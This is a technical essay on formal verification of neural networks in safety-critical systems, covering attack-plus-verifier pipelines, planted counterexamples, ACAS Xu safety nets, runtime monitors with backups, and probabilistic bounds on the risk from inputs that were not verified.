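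In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) combined attacks and verifiers at Airbus. Their research prototype networks take 216 loads on an aircraft and predict the stress at 81 places in its structure. They checked the networks for local stability, which means that if each load changes by up to 5%, no predicted stress may change by more than 5%, or by more than 1 unit if the prediction lies between −10 and 10. Airbus had previously checked this by random sampling around each input, which was slow and covered only part of each neighborhood.

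The new pipeline first runs a PGD attack to look for a counterexample around each of 1,000 test points. CROWN, a fast incomplete verifier, then tries to prove stability for the points where the attack finds none. A slower complete verifier runs on the points CROWN can't prove stable, with a limit of 300 seconds per point. The table gives the number of undecided points for two networks, one trained for 2 passes through the data and the other for 500.

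| Undecided points | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the attack | 558 (55.8%) | 552 (55.2%) |
| After the incomplete verifier | 4 (0.4%) | 23 (2.3%) |
| After the complete verifier | 0 | 0 |

The pipeline took 16.6 seconds for the first network, compared with 267 for the complete verifier alone, and 320 seconds for the second, compared with 1,091. The last 23 points for the second network, which were the hardest, took 307 of the pipeline's 320 seconds.

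The attack failed on 1,110 points across the two networks, and the verifiers later proved all of them stable, so a failed attack correctly indicated stability every time. But the networks were small, and nobody had trained them to be stable, which is probably why a simple attack succeeded at about 44% of the points. Ducoffe and colleagues expect that more stable networks may require more advanced attacks. They also acknowledge that the pipeline covers only the neighborhoods of a finite number of points, leaving the inputs between them unexamined.

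The 2026 competition offers broader evidence in the same direction. On the problem sets where SuperSimple had results, its single standard attack found 1,007 violations and α,β-CROWN found 1,042. These counts exclude one benchmark built to defeat attacks. A simple attack therefore found most of the violations that any tool found, though the comparison can't include violations that every tool missed.

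### Counterexamples that attacks miss

Counting missed violations requires knowing where they are. Zhou and colleagues know this for their benchmark, SoundnessBench, because they planted the counterexamples. Such a benchmark can also catch false proofs that would otherwise go unnoticed. In the 2023 competition, for example, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No other tool could refute any of them, and the proofs later turned out to be unsound. The problem set is still in use. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 of its problems, while the next best tool reported 123. No tool found a violation, so the results don't show whether the other 77 proofs are right.

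Zhou and colleagues train each network on 20 random inputs, each surrounded by a box of allowed changes. For ten of them, they choose a random point near a corner of the box and train the network to misclassify it. A box with 25 inputs has more than 33 million corners. At the same time, they train the network to resist attacks everywhere else in all 20 boxes. Two features of the training keep the planted points hidden:

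- The wrong class wins by only a small margin. A large margin would make the point easier for an attack to find.
- At each step, the network trains against attacks from up to 300 recent rounds instead of only the latest, so it doesn't lose its resistance to earlier ones.

They then attacked the planted boxes with PGD, using 1,000 random starting points and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. On two networks, the counterexamples lay an average of 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified input, in boxes that extend 0.5 and 0.2 from their centers. If the misclassified region in the first case were a cube extending 0.00026 from its center, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the 25-dimensional box, and random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

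The verifiers' own searches did little better. For most network designs, the tools found few or none of the planted counterexamples within 100 seconds. No tool found any of the 34 counterexamples hidden in the four networks with two convolutional layers. One version of α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 13 of the 40 ordinary boxes in these networks, leaving 27 undecided. An engineer would therefore have 61 boxes with an unknown verdict and no successful attack, and the property is false in at least 34 of them. That proportion depends on how many counterexamples Zhou and colleagues planted, so it doesn't generalize to other networks. But the result shows that an unsafe box can have the same record that an engineer might cite as evidence of safety.

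The benchmark exposed bugs in three verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, gave wrong results on the same networks. Both calculate bounds with the same software library, whose code relied on a wrong assumption about one type of layer. Agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence when they share code.

How well a counterexample is hidden depends on who is looking. In the 2025 version of the benchmark, as Kaulen and colleagues describe it, every problem had a counterexample. The 2026 version had 60 problems on two new networks, and some of the properties were true. The tools found very different numbers of violations:

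| Tool | Violations found |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 |
| Vibecheck | 39 |
| n2v | 14 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 |
| PyRAT | 7 |
| CORA | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 |

SuperSimple nearly matched the winner on ordinary problems but found no violations in these. The best two tools found most of the violations, so a better search may find a counterexample that another search missed.

SoundnessBench's results may not generalize far, because its networks are small, its data is synthetic, and hiding the counterexamples took special effort. In a follow-up on one design, training against only the latest round of attacks left no hidden counterexamples. Networks trained in the usual way may rarely contain hidden counterexamples, and the Airbus results fit that view. But this is hard to confirm, because anyone can count only the violations that were planted or that some tool finds. A reviewer also can't always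 assume that no one planted a violation, because a dishonest developer could use SoundnessBench's training method to hide one.

The strength of the evidence for the 600 unresolved boxes depends on how each box was searched, so the engineer should record the attack methods, starting points, number of steps and random seeds for each one. On one SoundnessBench network, for example, α,β-CROWN found between 55.6% and 66.7% of the planted counterexamples, depending on which of five seeds was used. Finding no counterexample in a box may justify more confidence in it, or a lower estimate of its risk, but if the claim covers every input, the box is still unresolved.

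## Can a runtime monitor and a backup system cover the unresolved inputs?

An engineer can handle unresolved inputs safely without knowing whether the network violates the property on them. If a runtime monitor detects that an input lies in an unresolved box, the system can ignore the network and use a backup that the engineer already trusts. This works well when the monitor is reliable, the backup is safe and the unresolved region is small. A collision avoidance system for aircraft nearly meets all three conditions.

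### A network with a table in reserve

The original version of ACAS Xu uses lookup tables. For each combination of distance, angles, speeds and time, the tables hold a score for each of the five pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The tables take up about 4 GB, which is a lot for aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained much smaller neural networks to imitate the tables, but the networks sometimes give the wrong advice.

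Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, kept the networks but added a "safety net", an extract of the original table for the inputs on which they could not prove that a network agrees with it. They built it as follows:

1. They fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second and considered only horizontal avoidance. This left three inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction and its heading. They cut this space into 304,000 boxes, with neighboring points of the table as corners.
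2. For each box, they asked whether all the advice the network can give inside the box is advice that the table gives for that box.
3. DeepPoly, a fast verifier that calculates over-approximations, answered "proved" or "unknown" for every box in about 15 minutes.
4. Two slower, complete verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, worked on the unknowns for another 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network.
5. Every box that still had no proof went into the safety net.

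In flight, a check module looks up the current input once a second. If the input lies in a stored box, the system uses the table. Otherwise, it uses the network. For 87% of the boxes, the table gives only one piece of advice, so the network has to match it. The other boxes lie on a border between different pieces of advice, where the network may give any of them.

This design counts unknowns as failures, as certified accuracy does, but here a mistaken "failure" costs only a few bytes of memory.

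Each stored box takes 24 bytes, for two opposite corners with three coordinates each. Damour and colleagues report 974 kB of failed boxes for an earlier network design, or about 40,600 boxes (13% of the total), and about 4 kB for each of two new designs, or about 170 boxes (0.06%). *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives higher figures for the same study's two best designs, 162 kB and 39 kB, or about 6,750 and 1,625 boxes. By either account, the new designs left at most a few percent of the boxes unproved.

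However, Damour and colleagues found that the boxes that needed the slow verifiers were mainly those where the system orders a turn. Similarly, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, found that five widely used networks agreed with the tables on 92–99% of the states where the right advice is "clear of conflict", but on only 57–70% of those that require a turn. The backup may therefore cover a tiny part of the domain and still handle many of the encounters the system is meant for.

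### Whether the stored region stays small

Fixing the speeds made the problem much easier. Even if all 304,000 boxes had failed, storing them would have taken only 7.3 MB. With both speeds free to vary, there are about 36.8 million boxes. Pagetti (2023), one of the project's researchers, reports in the presentation *CertifAI* that verification took 29 days for one set of networks and succeeded on 93.4% of these boxes. Verifying another set took three days and succeeded on 92.9%, while the original networks would have needed more than a year. For the first set, storing the 2.4 million unverified boxes at 40 bytes each would take about 97 MB, which is still far less than 4 GB but no longer negligible.

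Christensen and colleagues rebuilt the design for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They compared the networks with the tables at every grid point instead of running a verifier, so no verdict was unknown.

| System | Points where the network is right | Size of networks | Size of stored exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
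| Climbs and descents | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

In the second system, the 2.23% of points that the networks get wrong take up 99.4% of the memory. A more compact file format would reduce the total from about 223 MiB to an estimated 20 MiB. Christensen and colleagues point out that this method can make even a poor network safe, though it would need a larger table.

This guarantee is narrower than a proof over boxes because it holds only at the grid points. In operation, the system rounds each input to the nearest grid point, and the guarantee does not cover the effect of this rounding. The full ACAS Xu would also have about 1.2 billion states in each part of the system, instead of 53,792.

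Boniol and colleagues dropped the networks and stored each of the five tables as a binary decision diagram, a graph that merges the identical branches of a decision tree. This reduced each table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing any of the advice. They estimated that a network with a safety net would need at least 65 MB per table. The diagrams leave out the numerical scores behind the advice, so they can't handle encounters with several intruders at once. Still, before building a monitor around a network, an engineer should check whether the backup alone would be enough.

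### Detecting the region in time

The collision avoidance system stores the inputs for which it should not rely on the network. In *Verification of the learned model*, guidance on the University of York's website, Grese and Pasareanu suggest storing the proved regions instead and using them as "guards" during operation. Their method groups the training data into single-label clusters. A verifier then finds a radius around each cluster's center within which the network always gives the same label. A guard built this way would use the network inside these regions and the backup everywhere else.

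An entry missing from a list of unproved boxes makes the system use the network's answer without a proof, while one missing from a list of proved regions makes it use the backup unnecessarily, which is usually the safer error. A list of proved regions also catches inputs outside the domain the engineer analyzed. But it may be much longer, and regions drawn around cluster centers leave gaps between them. Grese and Pasareanu's proofs show only that the network's answer is constant within a region. Whether that answer is right depends on the labels in the data.

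For some properties, the monitor doesn't need a list. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes monitors that check each action as the controller proposes it. In one example, a value p, such as the distance to an obstacle, must stay above zero, and the controller chooses a velocity v for the next T seconds. The monitor checks that p + Tv is above zero, and a fallback controller takes over if it isn't. An engineer can also give this formula to a neural network verifier before deployment.

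A monitor can make such a direct check only if it has the information needed to judge the output. Checking every piece of collision advice against the table would require carrying the whole table, which the networks were meant to avoid. Local robustness is also harder to monitor, because it concerns all the inputs near the current one, and running the network once tests only one of them.

The monitor also has to switch to the backup early enough, because a moving system can't stop instantly. Engineers often use the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller and a monitor that switches between them. According to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), the backup has to take over before the system becomes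 unsafe or leaves the region from which the backup can recover.

For example, a vehicle traveling at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to react, the stopping distance is 50 meters. If the monitor correctly detects an unresolved input 30 meters from a wall, the vehicle will still hit the wall. The network may therefore act only when a proof covers the current input and the backup could still recover if the next input is unresolved.

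*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes doing some of the verification during operation. The monitor calculates an over-approximation of the states the system could soon reach, and a verifier checks only that region. If the check fails, a fail-safe can start before the system leaves the certified region. In a satellite rendezvous case study, this added little computing overhead. With this method, engineers don't have to verify the whole domain in advance, but an unknown or late verdict would also have to trigger the fail-safe.

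### Whether the backup is safe

A backup can be much less capable than the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that the backup offer a simple, verified way to maintain or recover safety. A delivery robot, for example, may only need to stop.

In the collision avoidance system, the backup is the original table. Damour and colleagues treat this table as the specification, so the combined system is correct if it gives the table's advice. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against ten published safety properties and found that four fail in at least one of the five tables. Other researchers had already proved these properties for some of the networks, so a network can satisfy a property that the table it imitates violates. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the properties should be the standard.

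Even answering every input correctly doesn't establish that aircraft stay apart, because each piece of advice changes the situation in which the system gives the next one. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) modeled the system as a closed loop, with the aircraft following the advice, and found unsafe encounters for an early set of networks. A safety case for the hybrid system therefore needs separate evidence that following the table prevents collisions. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) developed argument patterns for this system.

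### Multiplying the probabilities

If neither the network nor the backup is certain to work, multiplying their failure probabilities usually underestimates how often both fail, because an input that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying is valid. The idea came from work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could credibly claim that it is free of faults. The other is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no faults.

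Call the complex channel A, and let p_A be the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand, an occasion when the system has to act. Call the simple channel B, and let p_B be the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The system fails only if both channels fail. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This gives

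P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

p_A and p_B can be multiplied here because whether B is imperfect depends on its design as a whole, not on the particular demand. Once both values are known, A's failure on a hard demand gives no further information about whether B has a flaw.

In practice, nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and a fault may affect both channels, for example if the engineers misunderstood a requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such common causes:

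P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

Here p_A and p_B are the assessors' estimates, assuming no common fault. Littlewood and Rushby consider C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻² plausible for a well-made system. These values give a bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ reduces their product to 10⁻⁸, but C keeps the total just above 10⁻⁵.

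The engineer with 600 unresolved boxes can use the same formula, treating each input as a demand. Suppose 1% of the inputs in use fall in those boxes. If the verifier is sound, the network violates the property on at most that 1%, so 10⁻² is a cautious value for p_A. If the monitor and backup together have a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and C is again 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

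This calculation can go wrong if the monitor relies on the verifier's list of proved boxes. If a bug marks a bad box as proved, the monitor won't switch to the backup, and the network will stay in control for inputs in that box. The engineer has to allow for this in C or use a monitor that checks the outputs directly.

### When monitors cause accidents

Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring properties taken from the safety case rather than from the detailed software requirements, which may be wrong. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a monitor for the distribution of fuel between the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier.

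False alarms can be dangerous too. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor, working as specified, reset part of the electronics when it received roll rates above 40 degrees per second, which its designers had considered implausible. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The reset blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

Some switches to the backup will be false alarms, because the property may hold throughout many of the unresolved boxes. In the collision avoidance system these false alarms do no harm, since the table's advice is the standard of correctness. If the backup is an emergency stop on a motorway, however, every unnecessary switch creates a risk, so shrinking the unresolved region with more verification makes the system safer as well as more useful.

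### Where the approach runs out

A list of boxes is practical for three or five inputs, but not for a camera image with thousands. For images, engineers often instead use a monitor that estimates whether an image resembles the training data. According to Pagetti, her group's research shows that even a perfect monitor of this kind can reject images that the network handles correctly, and that the best detector of unfamiliar images is not always the best detector of errors.

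*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) avoids the problem by giving the final decision to a small network. A large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a safety module with two layers of 32 neurons. The module also reads a few simple sensors, such as 11 distance measurements, and chooses the robot's action. The verification covers every list of numbers the large model could send, so it holds even if the large model misreads the scene. Outside the certified region, a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. Using a shield only where there is no proof builds on *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

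Corsi and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the system needs the shield. The share of steps spent in the uncertified region is at most d × u, where u is that region's share of the input volume and d is the frequency of the system's most common inputs divided by the average frequency. With u = 6% and d = 5, the limit is 30% of steps. A small uncertified region therefore guarantees rare use of the shield only if the system's inputs are fairly spread out.

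The shielded robots had no safety violations in any of the three simulated settings. However, the certificate guarantees only with high probability that at most a fraction ρ of the certified volume is unsafe, and the shield is off in that volume. If ρ were 0.1%, with d = 5 and 94% of the volume certified, the guarantee would still allow violations on almost 0.5% of steps, which is too many for most safety cases. The design also requires a safety rule that can be written in terms of a few sensor readings. This is possible for avoiding walls, but not for most of what people want from a language model.

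A system that crosses scattered unresolved boxes may also keep switching controllers. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that safety filters, which use optimization to correct actions during operation, can introduce such chattering. The Simplex architecture limits the network to the region where engineers can certify that the backup would recover, and cautious certificates keep that region small. Jäger and colleagues' system calculates the region during operation to suit the current situation and switches between several backups. It stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

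The hardest cases are systems with no safe fallback, such as an aircraft in flight, which can't shut down as a reactor can. The collision avoidance networks have an exact backup only because they imitate an existing table, but people usually train a network because nobody has a simple program that does the job. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant learned components often share faults, so a second network is a poor substitute. The paper recommends using different algorithms or sensors instead, which reduces shared faults but doesn't make the backup perfect.

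There is also little evidence from real use. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies, including work on runtime verification and shielding, and lists limited real-world validation among the main gaps. If the engineer has no trustworthy backup for some of the 600 boxes, the remaining options are to keep the system away from those inputs or to show that their risk is small enough to accept.

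## How much risk can the unresolved inputs carry?

With a sound verifier, violations can occur only in the unresolved region, so the probability that an input in use causes a violation is at most r, the probability that the input falls in that region. If 20% of inputs fall there, the risk is at most 20% per input, even if every one of them causes a violation. A bound that high would be adequate for few safety cases, but random tests can lower it a great deal.

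### The bound after n clean tests

Let q be the probability that an input violates the property, given that it falls in the unresolved region. The overall risk is r × q, and an engineer can limit q by testing. Suppose the engineer draws n inputs independently from the part of the operational profile that lies in the unresolved region, and the network satisfies the property on all of them. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − q)ⁿ. A large q would make it very unlikely, so the engineer can reject every q for which the chance is below 5%. The largest remaining value solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the solution is close to 3/n. With 95% confidence, then,

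P(violation) ≤ r × 3/n.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses the exact form of this rule. Showing that at least a fraction R of a region is safe, with a chance δ of being wrong, requires n = ln δ / ln R tests with no failures. For R = 99.9% and δ = 5%, that is 2,995 tests.

The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true risk were above the bound, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Stating the probability that the true risk is below the bound would require a prior belief about the risk, as in Bayesian reliability models.

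In the running example, the 600 unresolved boxes fill 6% of the domain's volume. Suppose 20% of the inputs encountered in use fall in these boxes, and the engineer can run 3,000 tests.

| Evidence, if all tests pass | Calculation | Bound on the risk per input |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs only | r | 0.2 |
| 3,000 tests spread over the whole operational profile | 3/3,000 | 0.001 |
| Proofs, and 3,000 tests in the unresolved boxes | 0.2 × 3/3,000 | 0.0002 |
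| The same, with volume wrongly used for r | 0.06 × 3/3,000 | 0.00006 |

Concentrating the tests on the unresolved boxes improves the bound by a factor of 1/r, which is five here. Tests the engineer chose by attack don't count toward n because they are not random draws from the profile.

The proofs reduce the number of test runs needed, but not always the amount of data. If the engineer's only source of realistic inputs is a log, it takes about 15,000 logged inputs to find 3,000 in the unresolved boxes. Running the network on all 15,000 would give a bound of 3/15,000, which is also 0.0002. The proofs help when each test takes a lot of time or money, for example because it needs a long simulation, or when the engineer can generate realistic inputs inside the boxes directly. The bound from tests over the whole profile doesn't rely on the verifier. If a bug made some of the 9,400 proofs false,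 the 0.0002 bound that relies on them could be wrong, but the 0.001 bound from testing the whole profile would still hold.

Whether 0.0002 is small enough depends on how often the system runs. A collision avoidance system that gives advice once a second handles 3,600 inputs an hour, so this bound allows up to 0.72 violations per hour of operation. To show at most one violation in 10,000 hours, the engineer would need about 21.6 million clean tests in the unresolved boxes. Running these tests on a small network takes very little computing time, but that many independent and realistic inputs are hard to obtain.

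A claim about risk can still hold after a failed test, unlike a claim about every input. If the engineer fixed n in advance, one failure in n tests raises the 95% limit on q from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. One failure in 3,000 tests would therefore raise the bound from 0.0002 to about 0.0003.

All of this assumes that one run of the network shows whether an input passes. One run is enough to check a rule such as "never advise clear of conflict here", but not to check local robustness.

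### Volume and use

A verifier's results show how much of the domain it has proved but not how often each part occurs in use, so it is easy to mistake a region's share of the domain's volume for its share of use. In the example, this mistake makes the risk look less than a third as large as the evidence supports.

The same mistake can enter through the tests. If an engineer picks test points evenly from the boxes, the results put an upper bound on the fraction of the boxes' volume that violates the property, not on q. Suppose violations fill 0.05% of that volume, all in one corner. There is a 22% chance that 3,000 evenly spread tests all pass, and the engineer would then correctly conclude that violations fill at most 0.1% of the boxes. But if 10% of the inputs that reach the boxes fall in that corner, q is 10% and the overall risk is 2%, a hundred times the bound of 0.0002.

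The value of r also has to come from data. If 200 of 1,000 logged inputs fall in the boxes, the best estimate of r is 20%, but the upper 95% limit is about 22%. Using 22% raises the bound to 0.00022. Either limit could be wrong, so the combined confidence is only 90%. A new system has no log, so the engineer can instead use Corsi and colleagues' limit, d × u, which gives a cautious r based on an assumption about how concentrated the inputs are.

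### Counting the violations

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample, so a network that fails at one point gets the same verdict as one that fails on half the domain. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) instead pose the problem of counting the violating inputs. The count is finite because a computer stores inputs with limited precision. Dividing it by the total number of inputs in the domain gives the violation rate.

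Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains an input that violates the property and whether it contains one that satisfies it. If it contains both, the method splits the region and checks each half the same way. It stops when every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then counts the inputs in the unsafe pieces. In a toy example with 10,201 possible inputs, it finds 8,951 violations, a rate of 87.7%. If the verifier is incomplete, the count can be too high, which is at least the cautious direction for a risk estimate.

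Even deciding whether a single violation exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. An exact count took between three and four hours on networks with two inputs and 64 neurons, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours.

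They therefore also offer an approximate method, CountingProVe. It cuts the domain in two so that the violations found by sampling divide about evenly, picks one half at random and repeats the process until it can count the remaining violations exactly. It then scales the count up to the whole domain and divides it by a safety factor of 2^β. A single run overestimates the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The method takes the lowest result of t runs, so its lower limit is wrong only if every run was too high, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). With the published settings, β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is below 1%. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit.

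One property tested on the aircraft networks is that "clear of conflict" must never be the lowest-ranked advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. After running for four hours on one network, CountingProVe put the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%.

Plain sampling seems to estimate the violation rate better than CountingProVe. For another of the aircraft networks, CountingProVe took 246 minutes to place the rate between 0.45% and 5.01%. A later paper, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), tested the same network and property on a million random inputs. This took 0.6 seconds and gave a rate of 0.75%, with a 95% sampling margin of less than 0.02 percentage points either way. Both answers carry a small chance of error, so the slower method isn't more rigorous. Only the exact count avoids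 statistical error, and it isn't feasible for networks of this size.

Both figures are also shares of the input volume, so the violation rate equals the probability of a violation only if every input is equally likely. In actual flight, some inputs are more likely than others.

### Locating the safe inputs

A runtime monitor would need the locations of the violations, which a rate doesn't give. The enumeration paper's method, ε-ProVe, returns a list of safe boxes. It runs the network on n random inputs from a box. If all of them satisfy the property, it adds the box to the safe list, and if all violate it, to the unsafe list. If the results are mixed, it splits the box and repeats the test on each part, down to a minimum size.

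ε-ProVe guarantees, with probability at least α, that no box on the safe list has more than a fraction 1 − R of its volume in violation. The number of tests per box rises slowly with the number of boxes. With α = 99.9% and R = 99.5%, about 3,250 tests per box are enough for up to 10,000 boxes. On the aircraft network for which sampling found 99.25% of the domain to be safe, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to return 2,462 boxes covering 97.47% of the domain.

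"Safe" here is a much weaker claim than "proved". Up to 0.5% of each of those boxes may still be unsafe, so an engineer should not move a box from the unresolved list to the proved list on this evidence. RF-ProVe, the method from the 2025 paper by Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, has the same limitation. It builds its boxes with a collection of randomized decision trees, which keeps the list shorter, and accepts a box after enough tests without a failure.

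One benefit of testing each of the 600 boxes separately is that the overall bound would no longer depend on how use is divided among them. The current bound of 0.0002 does, because it came from 3,000 tests shared among all the boxes, about five each. By the ε-ProVe formula, 9,363 tests in every box, or 5.6 million in total, would show with 95% confidence that no box has more than 0.1% violations, provided that none of the tests finds a violation and that the tests match the use within each box. The overall bound would still be 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002. A network that runs a million inputs in under a second would finish these tests in under six seconds.

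### Proving part of an unresolved box

Preimage approximation can turn part of an unresolved box into a proved one, which sampling can't do. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that lead to them. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calculates an under-approximation of it, a collection of non-overlapping polytopes (shapes with flat sides) in which every input is certain to give an acceptable output. The method repeatedly splits the input region and adjusts the polytopes to cover as much volume as possible. The engineer can stop it at any time and keep what it has covered so far.

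This makes it possible to prove a claim such as "the property holds on at least 90% of this region". The guarantee is again about volume, but it doesn't rely on sampling the network's behavior, so the polytopes contain no violations. In one test, an aircraft is climbing above a descending intruder, and the right advice is "clear of conflict". Using six polytopes, PREMAP proved in 5.6 seconds that the network gives this advice on 90.8% of the region. The method stopped there because it had reached its target of 90%, so the other 9.2% is not known to be unsafe.

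Such a result for the 600 boxes would reduce r directly. If PREMAP proved 90% of each box, and use were spread evenly within the boxes, r would fall from 20% to 2%, and the bound after 3,000 tests in the unproved remainder would fall to 0.00002.

Zhang and colleagues also report a case that α,β-CROWN left unknown after 267 seconds, in which every pixel of a handwritten digit could change by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. PREMAP covered the whole region with two polytopes in three seconds. However, Zhang and colleagues estimated this coverage by sampling, so a small part of the region could remain uncovered, and the result falls just short of a proof for every input.

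Results on images worsen quickly as the allowed changes grow. When an attacker could alter a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the middle of a digit, one polytope covered everything. For a 4 × 4 patch, 678 polytopes covered about 43% of the inputs that the network classifies correctly.

### Verifiers that return a probability

Some verifiers use statistical methods when they can't produce a proof. One of them, NNV, usually relies on over-approximations but also has a mode based on conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting error margins. In Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 verification competition, NNV's developers write that this mode handles large networks better but gives "only probabilistic guarantees". The competition's scoring had no separate category for such results, so anyone who cites an NNV verdict in a safety case should check which mode produced it.

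Several of NNV's developers explain a recent version of the approach in a paper on networks that label every pixel of an image (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*). It works as follows:

1. Choose a probability distribution over the allowed changes to the image.
2. Draw some inputs from it, run the network on them and build a rough set of expected outputs.
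3. Draw m further inputs, called the calibration sample, and measure how far each output lies from the rough set.
4. Sort these distances, choose one near the top and widen the rough set by that amount.

The verifier then uses the widened set like an over-approximation and accepts the property if the whole set satisfies it.

The guarantee contains two probabilities, one inside the other. With m = 8,000 and the second-largest distance, they are 99.9% and 99.7%. The inner one means that a new input, drawn at random from the chosen distribution, has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the widened set. The outer one reflects the randomness of the calibration sample. If the engineer repeated the whole calibration many times, at least 99.7% of the repetitions would produce a set that good. The network, the original image and the property are fixed, and the guarantee does not cover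 inputs from any other distribution.

An accepted property can therefore still fail on up to 0.1% of inputs from the chosen distribution. For a single property, 8,000 clean tests would give a slightly better limit at the same confidence, about 0.07%. The conformal method's advantage is that one guarantee covers a complicated output all at once. On street scenes of 720 × 960 pixels, it took about 18 minutes per image to class each of the 691,200 pixels as robust, non-robust or unknown, so even this kind of verifier returns unknowns.

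In *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) start from the input distribution and calculate how probability spreads through the layers. In one example with two inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3, both neurons in the next layer are zero with probability one half. The method could in principle use an operational profile directly as the input distribution. But it loses information by merging inputs into broad categories. Zhang and Wiklicky describe it as an average-case analysis that is not safe in the worst case, so it gives an estimate of the risk rather than an upper limit.

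### What breaks the bound

The formula r × 3/n assumes that the n tests are independent, but real test data are often far from independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are successive seconds from 30 recorded encounters between aircraft. Inputs one second apart are nearly the same, so the engineer may have little more than 30 independent tests. The limit on q is then about 3/30, and the bound rises from 0.0002 to 0.02. The engineer also has to draw a fresh sample after retraining the network until it passes tests it had failed, because those passes are no longer evidence about new inputs.

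The operational profile can also be wrong from the start or change later. If the share r of inputs that land in the unresolved boxes rises from 20% to 60%, the bound triples to 0.0006. This change is easy to detect, because a monitor can count those inputs. A shift inside the boxes is harder to notice and can do more damage. The 3,000 tests are consistent with a cluster of violations that receives 0.1% of the inputs in the boxes. If a new flight route raises the cluster's share to 10%, the risk rises to 2% while r stays at 20%. The proofs still guarantee that the risk is no higher than the current r, but the factor 3/n is valid only for the distribution that the engineer tested.

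An adversary who chooses the inputs removes both factors. Someone flying a drone can pick a speed and heading that bring an aircraft's system into an unresolved box, so r can be as high as 1. Inside the box, the attacker looks for the worst input rather than a typical one. A violation as tiny as those Zhou and colleagues planted poses negligible risk under random use, but an attacker who knows where it is can trigger it every time. For a system that faces such attackers, random tests that find no violations put no useful limit on the risk from the 600 boxes.

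## Does an unknown verdict make the property more or less likely to hold?

An unknown verdict makes the property more likely to hold if the verifier often fails to prove true properties and the attack rarely misses a counterexample. If the verifier proves nearly every true property and the attack often misses counterexamples, an unknown verdict makes the property less likely to hold.

The answer matters most for systems that face attackers, because risk bounds from random tests fail when an attacker chooses the inputs. A probability that the property holds throughout the unresolved boxes still applies, because if the property does hold there, no input an attacker picks from those boxes can violate it.

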